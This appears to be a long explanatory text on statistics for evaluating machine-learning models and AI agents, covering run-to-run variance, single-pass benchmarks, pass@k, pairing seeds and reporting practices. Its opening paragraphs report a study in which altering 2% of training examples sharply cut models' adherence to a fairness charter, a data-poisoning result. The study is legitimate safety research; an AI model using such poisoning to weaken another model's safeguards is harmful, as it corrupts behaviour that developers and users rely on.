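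Run-to-run variation would have to be enormous to explain the main finding, a fall of more than 50 percentage points in how often each of three models followed a charter of fair rules for assigning crews to trading voyages. The models read documents about the charter, then practised on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers changed 2% of the practice examples to favour the cheapest price over the charter. The same change took a 12-billion-parameter model from 65% to 9% and a 27-billion-parameter model from 75% to 5%.

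The smaller differences are much less certain. Four 27-billion-parameter control models read only unrelated text, in different amounts, and followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. The rate shows no steady trend with the amount of text, so its standard deviation of about 8 points is a crude estimate of the variation between runs. Each model was tested on 3,000 decisions, which would give a standard error of less than 1 point if this variation were ignored. With the smallest amount of charter documents, the rate was 48%, compared with 40% for the matching control. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 11 points, so this 8-point gain may be due to chance. With the largest amount, the gain was 32 points, which is much harder to explain by chance.

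Nobody knows whether the safeguards of the largest models vary between pretraining runs as much as those of small models do. Chang and colleagues tested one recipe at three sizes, and the extra correlation from sharing a pretraining run was 0.20 at 150 million parameters, 0.21 at 300 million and 0.17 at one billion. Three sizes over such a narrow range are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. It is also unclear whether emergent misalignment has a size threshold, because only three open models above 200 billion parameters have been tested, with two seeds each. Even for a single released model, a test with no failures does not determine how rare failures are.

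A cheaper experiment could narrow the first of these gaps. The seven-billion-parameter study that Chang and colleagues cite produced ten models that differ only in their starting weights. Giving all ten the same safety training would cost a small fraction of what pretraining them did, and would show whether the variation persists in models seven times as large.

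## Whether one pass through a large benchmark is enough for an AI agent

A claim about one finished system needs to account only for variation between attempts, not between training runs. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times per task. Each attempt therefore takes a lot of compute, so most researchers make one *pass* through a benchmark, meaning one attempt at each task, and report the share of tasks solved. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen agents on 107 planning and scheduling problems and repeated the test for only one agent. The best agent solved 35.51% of the problems and the second-best 34.58%, a gap of one problem.

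### How much one pass can vary

The case for one pass is that luck averages out. An agent will be lucky on some tasks and unlucky on others, and over hundreds of tasks most of this cancels. Suppose the agent solves task *i* with probability pᵢ, and attempts at different tasks are independent. One attempt scores 1 or 0 and has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Variances of independent attempts add up, so the number of solved tasks has a variance equal to the sum of these terms. Dividing the number by N tasks gives the score:

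standard deviation between passes = √(sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

Each term is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25 × N)/N, which is 1/(2√N). This limit is 2.2 percentage points for 500 tasks, 4.8 for 107 and 7.1 for 50.

On real benchmarks, the standard deviation between passes is usually well below the ceiling, because tasks that an agent always solves or never solves add nothing to the sum of p(1 − p). In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that operates a computer made five passes over 50 tasks. It got full credit on 40 tasks in every pass and never got full credit on five. Of the other five tasks, it solved four in four of the passes and the fifth in only one. The unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) from *c* successes in *m* attempts is c(m − c)/(m(m − 1)), which is 0.2 for each of these five tasks. The sum is 1.0, so the estimated standard deviation between passes is √1.0/50,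 or 2.0 points. The paper reports 1.8 points for a score that also gives partial credit.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, found the same pattern with a small coding agent. In eight passes over 128 tasks, the agent never solved 83 tasks and always solved 10, so all the observed variation between passes came from the other 35. Even if the agent solved each of those 35 half the time, the standard deviation between passes would be 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.4 if it solved all 128 half the time.

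The best evidence that a single pass is enough comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) reports that one agent scored 79.8%, 80.0%, 80.6%, 79.6% and 80.0% over five passes, a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Five passes give a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the upper end of its 95% interval is only 1.1 points.

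With few tasks, a fluke on one of them can decide a comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a five-task test in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one task it led by 0.300, which alone adds 0.060 to a five-task average. In three new runs of each configuration, the two scored the same on that task every time, and the overall lead fell to 0.0035. On a 500-task benchmark, the same fluke would have moved the average by 0.0006.

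The ceiling on a score's standard deviation holds however long the attempts are, but only if they are independent. A broken tool or an overloaded server can make many tasks in one pass fail together. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build and improve other agents, evaluated the same starting agents four or five times on each of five benchmarks and found standard deviations of 4.5 to 20.8 points. If the scores are percentages of tasks solved, the 14.5 points on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, would be possible only with about 12 or fewer independent tasks. Either these evaluations used very few tasks or tasks in the same pass failed together, and in both cases one pass would be a poor guide to an agent's performance.

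### Ten passes over SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation over 60,000 attempts. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained further on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two *scaffolds*, the programs that run an agent's loop and give it tools. These were their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. Each combination made ten passes over all 500 tasks at the temperature the model's developers suggest, and ten more at temperature zero. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation between passes in brackets.

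| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

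The gap between the best and worst of ten passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Such gaps widen as the number of passes grows. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so the gaps are what we would expect from the standard deviations. All twelve standard deviations are below the theoretical ceiling of 2.2 points.

Running an agent once through a large benchmark averages out some of the luck, but not enough to reliably detect improvements of the size that many papers report. If single-pass scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in this study, the difference between two single passes has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two identical agents would then differ by at least 2 points in about 35% of such comparisons and by at least 3 points in about 16%.

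### Agents at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the passes more alike. The standard deviation rose in four of the six combinations and stayed the same in the other two. With ten passes per combination, this is weak evidence that temperature zero makes scores noisier. Pooled across the six combinations, the standard deviation at temperature zero was between about 7% lower and 58% higher than at the suggested temperatures, so temperature zero is unlikely to reduce it by a useful amount.

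The rounding differences described earlier can change a word even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely one, and an agent's later steps build on that word. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the suggested temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, it was token 9 and token 32, respectively. Attempts at temperature zero therefore still diverged, typically after a few dozen tokens.

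In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the Django web framework. Two attempts at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

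Temperature zero can also change the result being measured. DeepSWE's score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2 scored about the same. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to get repeatable scores may get scores that vary just as much, from an agent configured in a way nobody would use.

Evaluators who use a model through a company's interface can't control the hardware or the batching. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) reports five test runs of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero on programs that mix ordinary code with written instructions. The standard deviation of the pass rate was 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the method.

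### How many passes a small gain needs

Bjarnason and colleagues put their standard deviations into the usual power formula, with a 0.05 significance threshold and 80% power. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per agent and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. At the highest, 1.8 points, these gains take 13 and 51 passes respectively. These figures follow correctly from the formula and apply to claims about these 500 tasks.

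The table also lists one or two passes for larger gains. For a 5-point gain, it lists two passes per agent at the median standard deviation and one at the lowest. But the formula needs a standard deviation, which can't be estimated from one pass and can be estimated only very roughly from two per agent, so a researcher who makes only those passes has to get the value from elsewhere.

Estimating the standard deviation reduces power, as described earlier for training runs, and the loss is large with so few passes. With two passes per agent, the t statistic must exceed 4.3 instead of 1.96. For a true gain of 5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula implies 92% power, but the t-test has only about 45%. A third pass per agent raises the t-test's power to about 86%. For a 2-point gain, the required number of passes rises from 9 to 10.

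Borrowing a standard deviation from another study is risky because its value depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. On the same 500 tasks, it was 0.37 points for the Chronos agent and 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The ceiling of 1/(2√N) is safer to assume because it requires no repeated passes.

### Success in at least one attempt, or in all of them

An average score measures how often the agent succeeds when it gets one try. For *k* attempts at a task, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed.

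Evaluators estimate both from a larger number of attempts, *m*, of which *c* succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts. Of the 120 possible sets of three attempts, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 97% and pass^3 is 20/120 = 17%. For k = 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate of 60%. The benchmark's pass@k and pass^k are averages over all tasks.

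Cubing the observed success rate is simpler and gives 0.6³ = 22% for pass^3, but it overestimates on average, because a rate that is too high by chance raises the cube by more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it. The counting formula doesn't have this bias, but its estimate for a single task is still crude. With only four failures in ten attempts, any five of the attempts include a success, so the formula gives exactly 100% for pass@5.

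Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, and another has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 70%. The first has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 70%, while the second has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. Researchers at Princeton University raise this point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Developers can find and fix failures that recur on the same tasks, but they can't predict failures that fall on different tasks each time. Running each task only once can't distinguish two such agents.

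For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, the average was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 below 1%, so the agent either consistently solved or consistently failed most of the tasks. The spread was narrower for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had an average of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Retrying helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where pass@5 was 24.9 points above the average. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this figure in their introduction as the gap between the best and worst cases, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points for DeepSWE in R2E-Gym.

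The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on how people will use the agent. pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. Extra attempts help much less if the user can't tell which one succeeded. pass^k suits an agent that repeatedly handles the same kind of request with nobody checking. Both measures depend strongly on *k*, so figures for different values of *k* are not comparable.

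Getting a good result from an agent can take far fewer runs than ranking two agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each and scored every result by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. But making three attempts, discarding any that broke the task's data rules, and keeping the best of the rest raised the median AUC by 0.0081 over one attempt. The study used only one task, so variation between runs could not average out across tasks.

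### The reliability of averaged runs

Some researchers choose the number of runs by *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the things they are measuring. For a single run, this is the intraclass correlation, ρ. Averaging *n* runs leaves the real variance unchanged and divides the noise variance by *n*, which gives

reliability of the mean of n runs = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

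This is the same quantity as the weight in partial pooling, written in terms of ρ. Psychologists call it the Spearman–Brown formula.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested agents on scientific work. In each of four tasks, the agent had to find a published specialist model, such as one that uses images to estimate how far away galaxies are, and run it correctly. They varied the information the agent received, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and its underlying model. This produced 432 configurations per task, and they ran each one five times. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs and ran out of time in others.

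Among runs that made a genuine attempt, ρ was 0.46, so 54% of the variance was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Averaging five runs raises the reliability to 5 × 0.46/(1 + 4 × 0.46) = 0.81, just above the conventional target of 0.8. Among all runs that finished, ρ was 0.39, and reaching 0.8 would take just over six runs. The researchers therefore recommend about five runs per configuration.

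A reliability of 0.8 still leaves many ranking errors. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, one run of each of two randomly chosen configurations puts them in the wrong order 26% of the time, and five runs of each do so 14% of the time. Reliability also depends on how much the configurations differ. On a task with astronomy questions, nearly every run relied on the same weak specialist model, so the configurations scored about the same. There ρ was 0.07, and reaching 0.8 would take 54 runs of each configuration.

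The five-run figure also applies to comparing configurations on one task at a time. A single pass over 500 tasks already averages 500 attempts. Across the six combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested at the suggested temperatures, average scores ranged from 16% to 64%, and the reliability of a single pass was about 0.99. But one pass of each could not distinguish DeepSWE from Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, and their averages were half a percentage point apart.

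*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses ρ differently, grouping results by question instead of by agent. Models had 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, the benchmark of assistant tasks, and at each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining documents. On GAIA, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. A high value here means that an agent gets consistent results when it repeats the same set of questions.

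One proposal is to trust an improvement in accuracy only if ρ improves too. Results from the same paper show why this rule fails. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with web search scored 63.5%, but GPT-5 had the lower ρ, 0.50 compared with 0.74. With 3,200 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference due to rerunning is about 0.7 points, so GPT-5 was clearly better on those questions.

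The standard deviation between passes is more useful than ρ for deciding whether one pass is enough, because a higher ρ does not mean a steadier score. On GAIA's 26 hardest questions, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, but the variances imply that GPT-5's score varied more between passes, with a standard deviation of about 6.0 points compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved only 6.6% of the questions, which left little room for its score to vary.

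### Which differences one pass can settle

The table uses the formulas above to show how far apart two agents' scores must be, after one pass each, to differ significantly at the 0.05 level for a claim about a fixed set of tasks. The middle column uses the ceiling on the standard deviation. The last column assumes the median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, adjusted for the number of tasks.

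| Tasks | Gap needed in the worst case | Gap needed with typical variation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 points | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 13.9 points | 9.3 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 4.2 points |
| 2,000 | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |

For 500 tasks with typical variation, the true gap must be about 5.9 points to give an 80% chance of a significant result, which is about 1.4 times the smallest observed gap that would be significant.

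By this standard, one pass was enough for Li and colleagues to separate their best agent from their weakest, which solved 14.0% of the problems, but nowhere near enough to separate first place from second. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, shows the same pattern over three rounds. Eight agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across the rounds. The agents in first, second and last place stayed the same, and any two rounds disagreed on the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents, all with similar average scores.

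Comparing outcomes task by task gives a sharper test than the table does. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If the agents are equally good at every task, each of these tasks is a coin flip, so a gap in tasks solved is significant when it exceeds about 1.96 times the square root of how many there are. With typical variation, two passes by the same agent over 500 tasks disagree on about 112 of them, so a significant gap is at least 21 tasks, or 4.2 points. If two agents disagree on only 50 tasks, a gap of 14 tasks, or 2.8 points, is enough.

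*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses this test on single passes and lists as a weakness that it treats each outcome as fixed, but the p-value does account for chance in the attempts. If the agents solve a task with probabilities *p* and *q*, they disagree on it with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals the sum of the two outcomes' variances plus (p − q)², so on average the test allows for at least as much noise as reruns would produce. The test doesn't measure how much either agent's score would change in another pass, so the researchers repeated their main comparison twice with one of their two models.

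When only one of two agents gets extra passes, the other's single pass limits the precision of the comparison. The Chronos agent averaged 80.0% over five passes, and the baseline scored 76.4% in one. The Chronos average has a standard error of 0.17 points, but the baseline's score could have a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. In that worst case, the 3.6-point lead is just short of statistical significance. Using two of the five passes on the baseline instead would have made the comparison more precise.

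With 500 tasks, one pass per agent is enough to establish a gap of more than about 6 points, even if the noise is unknown. Between roughly 3 and 6 points, whether one pass is enough depends on how many tasks the agents disagree on. Detecting a true gain of 2 points takes about ten passes per agent on the same 500 tasks. For a claim about software repair in general, adding new tasks is a better use of the same compute than repeating passes, because the benchmark's tasks are a sample.

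## How to lay out a batch of runs for a fair comparison

The formulas in the earlier sections treat the gap between two configurations as the true difference plus independent noise. That holds only if the two groups of runs differ in no other way, such as the week they ran or how much they were tuned. Most of the choices that ensure this come before the first run.

### The target and the independent unit

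The design starts from the claim the researcher hopes to make, which determines whether to repeat the testing or the training. The plan also needs to state the smallest difference that would change a decision. Jarmak advises writing this threshold down before the results arrive, because otherwise the researcher may end up setting it to fit the observed difference.

The independent unit is the smallest part of the experiment that gets its own randomness and its own assignment to a configuration. In a simulated market with 100 trading agents and 1,000 time steps, the agents react to each other and each step depends on the last, so a run gives one independent observation, not 100,000. Giving the new method to half the agents in one market doesn't create more units, because their trades change the prices that the other half face. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of a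 simulated economy, therefore treats the seed of a whole simulation as the unit.

Software can also miscount units when it splits a long attempt into pieces. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on household tasks with a program that stored every turn as a separate row and copied the attempt's final outcome to each row. One successful attempt took 14 turns and one failed attempt took 50, so the success rate for the two was 50% by attempts but 22% by rows. They corrected the weighting in the training objective, but averaging over rows would also give the wrong success rate in a table of results.

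Runs with different seeds can share data too. If each seed draws a new random test set from one fixed dataset, the test sets overlap and the runs are correlated. *Beyond Differences* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating treatment effects, uses an established correction for this. For *J* seeds, with variance s² between the paired differences and correlation ρ between seeds,

variance of the average difference = s² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))

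With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 1.9 times what the ordinary formula gives, and adding seeds cannot bring it below half of s, the sample standard deviation. In the study's data, the draw of test cases typically accounted for 70% or 88% of the variance in the differences, depending on the measure, so a larger test set would have helped more than extra seeds.

### The same items for both configurations

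Each configuration should run on the same items, because a hard item then lowers both scores and largely cancels in the difference. With the item variance of 0.15 and attempt variance of 0.10 from earlier examples, if two models each answer their own random set of 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/500), or 3.2 points. If they answer the same 500 questions and each question is equally hard for both, only the attempt noise remains, and the standard error is 2.0 points. Separate sets would need 1,250 questions per model to match that.

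The configurations being compared have to run on identical items, with the same time limits, tool permissions and scoring program. A reviewer who checked one of Jarmak's own designs found that one configuration received a transformed copy of each code repository and the other received the original. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the tasks differed even though their labels matched.

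### Common random numbers

The same idea applies to randomness. *Common random numbers* means giving both configurations the same random draws within each replicate, so that a lucky draw helps both. Suppose each configuration has standard deviation σ between runs, and the two runs in a pair have correlation ρ. The difference within a pair has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², so the average over *n* pairs has

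variance of the average difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With σ = 2 points and five pairs, the standard error is 1.26 points at ρ = 0 and 0.57 at ρ = 0.8. A negative correlation would raise it above 1.26. If the two configurations have different spreads, the numerator becomes σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. *FlowCred* (2026), a method for training video generators, uses this kind of pairing during training by comparing candidate prompts on videos made with the same seeds.

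A paired test estimates the noise from only the *n* differences, which leaves *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with 2(*n* − 1) for a test on two separate groups of *n* runs each. With five pairs, this raises the multiple of the standard error used for a 95% interval from 2.31 to 2.78. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* describes paired evaluation without correlation as equivalent to independent runs, which is true of the estimate, but the paired interval is somewhat wider. The table shows how strong the correlation must be for pairing to narrow the interval.

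| Pairs of runs | Multiple, paired | Multiple, unpaired | Correlation at which pairing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 0.06 |

Pairing carries little risk with ten or more pairs, but with three it is risky unless there is good reason to expect a strong correlation within pairs.

### A separate random stream for each purpose

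Two programs with the same seed can still end up with different random draws. The toy generator from the first section turns seed 7 into 6, 1, 8, 11, 10. Suppose method A uses the first number to set its initial weights and the next two, 1 and 8, to order its data. Method B has an extra layer, so it uses two numbers for its weights and orders its data differently, by 8 and 11.

The remedy is to give each purpose its own stream of random numbers. The program can compute a seed from a label such as "experiment 12, replicate 3, data order" with a hash function, which turns text into a random-looking number. Both methods then see the same data order in replicate 3, whatever else they use random numbers for. Replicate 4 gets a different order because its label differs. Hashing also avoids the overlaps that occur when replicates and parallel processors both count upwards from nearby seeds.

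### When a shared seed correlates two training runs

Testing both methods on the same items nearly always makes their scores positively correlated. Using the same training seeds does so less reliably, because the seed has to help or hurt both methods alike and that effect has to last through training.

In *PolicyLong*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing texts to teach a language model to handle long documents. EntropyLong chooses all the texts before training, using the original model. PolicyLong chooses again at each of four stages, using the model as trained so far. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model with each method, using the same three seeds for both, and scored the resulting models on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs.

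| Seed | EntropyLong | PolicyLong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 74.93 | 76.67 | 1.74 |
| 43 | 75.15 | 76.60 | 1.45 |
| 44 | 74.84 | 76.65 | 1.81 |

Their paired t-test gave t = 15.1, p ≈ 0.004 and a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14 points. Pairing by seed didn't improve precision. The standard error is 0.110 points with pairing and 0.094 without it, because the two methods' scores have a correlation of −0.84 across seeds. The seed that was best for EntropyLong was worst for PolicyLong. Three pairs are too few to estimate the true correlation well, and unrelated numbers would give one at least this strong, in either direction, 36% of the time. The result doesn't depend on the pairing, because every PolicyLong run beat every EntropyLong run by at least 1.4 points, while runs of the same method differed by at most 0.3. The exact p-value does depend on the scores being normally distributed.

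Pairing seems to have helped a great deal in another study with three shared seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and with a version that also rewards variety among correct answers. On the smaller model, the new version gained 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Each method's scores varied much more across seeds, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.98 between the two methods' scores, and pairing cuts the standard error of the mean gain from 0.44 points to 0.10. On the larger model, the implied correlation is about 0.81. Fu and colleagues avoid strong claims of significance from three seeds.

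The contrast may arise from how much the methods differ. Fu and colleagues changed one term of the training objective, so two runs with the same seed could stay on similar paths. PolicyLong's training texts differ from EntropyLong's from the first stage, because PolicyLong mixes in distracting passages that resemble the useful ones, so the same seed governs different data. Training can also amplify tiny differences until the seed hardly matters, as when Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with its original seed and got very different weights. A researcher should therefore plan the number of runs as if ρ were zero, and treat any precision gained from correlation as extra.

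### Interleaving runs over time and hardware

Conditions drift during a long batch. Software gets updated, a company changes the model behind its interface, and some machines round numbers differently from others. If all the runs of A come before the runs of B, the measured difference between them includes the drift.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show how much results can shift between batches. They trained agents to buy products in a simulated web shop, both with ordinary training and with their new weighting of attempts. The first experiment used one seed, and a later one used two new seeds.

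| | First experiment | Later experiment, two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.6% | 47.7%, 46.9% |
| New weighting | 70.3% | 56.3%, 60.2% |

Both methods did much worse in the later runs. A change in software or hardware could explain this, as could an easy first seed that both methods shared. The new weighting beat the baseline within each experiment, by 4.7 points in the first and by an average of 10.9 in the later one. But comparing its later results with the old baseline would have made it look 7.4 points worse, and comparing its earlier result with the later baseline would have made it look 23 points better. Using a baseline score copied from an earlier paper carries the same risk.

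The usual protection is *blocking*. A block is a group of runs that share the same conditions, such as one machine on one day, and it contains one run of every configuration. Differences between blocks then cancel when configurations are compared. Order within blocks also matters. If two equally good methods, A and B, get four runs each and scores drift upwards by half a point with each successive run, the order AAAABBBB makes B look 2 points better and ABABABAB makes it look half a point better, while ABBAABBA removes the drift completely. Real drift is rarely so regular, so randomizing the order within each block is safer than using a fixed pattern.

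Blocking works best when little changes during the batch. Jarmak recommends fixing the versions of the model, test program and scoring program, the exact prompts, the sampling settings, the state of each task, and the tools and permissions. If a provider offers no stable model version, the researcher should at least record the dates of the runs.

### Equal tuning effort

A new method usually gets more attention than the baseline. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how much this can matter. GRPO has a model answer each problem several times and trains it on the differences in score, so the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Koyluoglu's curriculum picks problems that the model is likely to solve only some of the time. The study compared this curriculum with random picking under ten combinations of problems per training step and answers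 per problem.

The learning rate had a large effect on the comparison. With four problems and four answers each, random picking scored 40.95% at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 36.89% at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The curriculum's average gain was 0.26 points when Koyluoglu ran both methods at 10⁻⁵, 1.31 points when both ran at 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 0.64 points when each method used its own best rate in all ten configurations.

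Settings that are the same for both methods can also favour one of them. In Koyluoglu's experiments, training changed only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. In one configuration, doubling the adapter's size left the results of random picking unchanged, but the curriculum's gain fell from 2.01 points to 0.48. The comparison with the smaller adapter was fair because both methods used it, but the size of the gain is specific to that setting.

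Koyluoglu tuned both methods by the same rule: try at least three learning rates, and extend the range until a lower and a higher rate both score worse than the best one. A fixed number of trials per method also works. Either way, tuning selects for luck as well as quality. With the noise in this study, the best of four equally good learning rates, each scored from two runs, would look about 0.6 points better than it is, which is nearly the whole average gain. The bias mostly cancels if both methods get the same number of tries, and it disappears if the researcher reruns the chosen settings with new seeds and reports only the new runs. In the study's programming experiments, Koyluoglu reran both methods after choosing the learning rate, and the curriculum led by 1.3 points in one configuration and 0.8 in the other.

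### Estimating the noise from 84 pairs of runs

Koyluoglu could run only two seeds per setting, which is far too few to estimate the noise in any one comparison. But the study had 84 settings, each a combination of batch configuration, method and learning rate, and the 84 pairs of runs together give a usable estimate of the noise.

The average absolute difference between the two runs in a pair was 0.90 points. If a single run has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2 × σ, and its expected absolute value is √(2/π) times that, or 1.13σ. This gives σ = 0.90/1.13 = 0.80 points. With 84 pairs, sampling error makes this estimate uncertain by about 16% either way. The difference between two configurations' averages, each over two runs, also has a standard error of 0.80 points, so a gain has to exceed 1.56 points to be significant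 at the 0.05 level.

Pooling assumes that all the settings are equally noisy and that the noise is normal. Some pairs differed by much more than 0.80 points, and a few very noisy settings would distort the estimate. If 90% of settings had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the rest had 2.6, the calculation from average gaps would still give 0.80, but the pooled standard deviation, which squares the gaps before averaging them, would be 1.0. The threshold of 1.56 would then be too strict for most settings and far too lenient for the noisy ones. Plotting the gap in each pair against the learning rate and batch size would show whether the noise depends on them.

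The gain averaged 0.64 points over the ten batch configurations, with a standard error of 0.80/√10 = 0.25, and is significant. That standard error covers only noise between seeds, so the result applies only to these ten configurations. Gains in individual configurations ranged from −1.36 to +2.07. Treating the ten as a sample of possible configurations gives a standard error of 0.33 and p of about 0.09, so the evidence that the curriculum helps in batch configurations generally is weaker.

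### Reporting the best seed

The best of five runs of the same method scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's mean. If the standard deviation is 2 points, comparing the best of five runs of a new method with the baseline's average makes the new method look 2.3 points better on average, even when the two are equally good. Reporting the best of five for both methods removes this bias only if both vary equally. Otherwise, it favors the more variable method. It also wastes runs, because the best of five varies about 1.5 times as much as the average of five.

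Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, showed how much a search over seeds could raise a score by training a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds. The average accuracy was 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but the worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. At the time, a gap of 1.82 points could justify a publication. Chance explains this gap, since the best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution would lie even further above the average than the best seed did. Some language-model training varies much more, as the three runs by Deshmukh and colleagues showed.

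Picard also pointed out that researchers can search for seeds without meaning to. Someone who makes 40 small changes to a program and keeps the one with the highest score has in effect tried 40 seeds, even if none of the changes does anything. Given the spread in scores that Picard found, this would add about half a point to the score.

The researcher should fix the list of seeds beforehand and report the results from all of them, with the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, as Picard suggests. If users will train five models and keep the best, that selection is part of the method being evaluated. In that case, the researcher should choose the best model on validation data, score it on separate test data, and repeat the whole procedure several times.

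### Dropping crashed runs

Suppose a method scores 76 when training works, but one run in five diverges and scores 30. Its true average is 66.8, but a researcher who discards the diverged runs as "crashed" reports 76.

Whether a failed run counts depends on what caused the failure. If a machine lost power, the failure is unrelated to the method, and the researcher should restart the run with the same seed, since a new seed would give the method a second draw. If the method caused training to diverge, run out of memory or exceed the time limit, the failure is a result, and the run should count at the score a user would have got. Researchers should set this rule before the batch starts, because they are more likely to look for a technical reason to discard a bad score than a good one.

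In their later experiments, Zhang and colleagues excluded runs affected by bugs, the runs of a larger model, and one set of runs of a smaller model, but kept the original archives. Disclosing exclusions helps, but readers can judge their effect only if the report lists how many runs were excluded for each method and the reason for each exclusion. When the cause of a failure is unclear, the researcher can analyze the data with and without the failed run and report both results.

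### Adding runs until the result is significant

If two methods are identical, a researcher who tests five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 gets a significant result about 14% of the time. With ten tests, it happens about 19% of the time.

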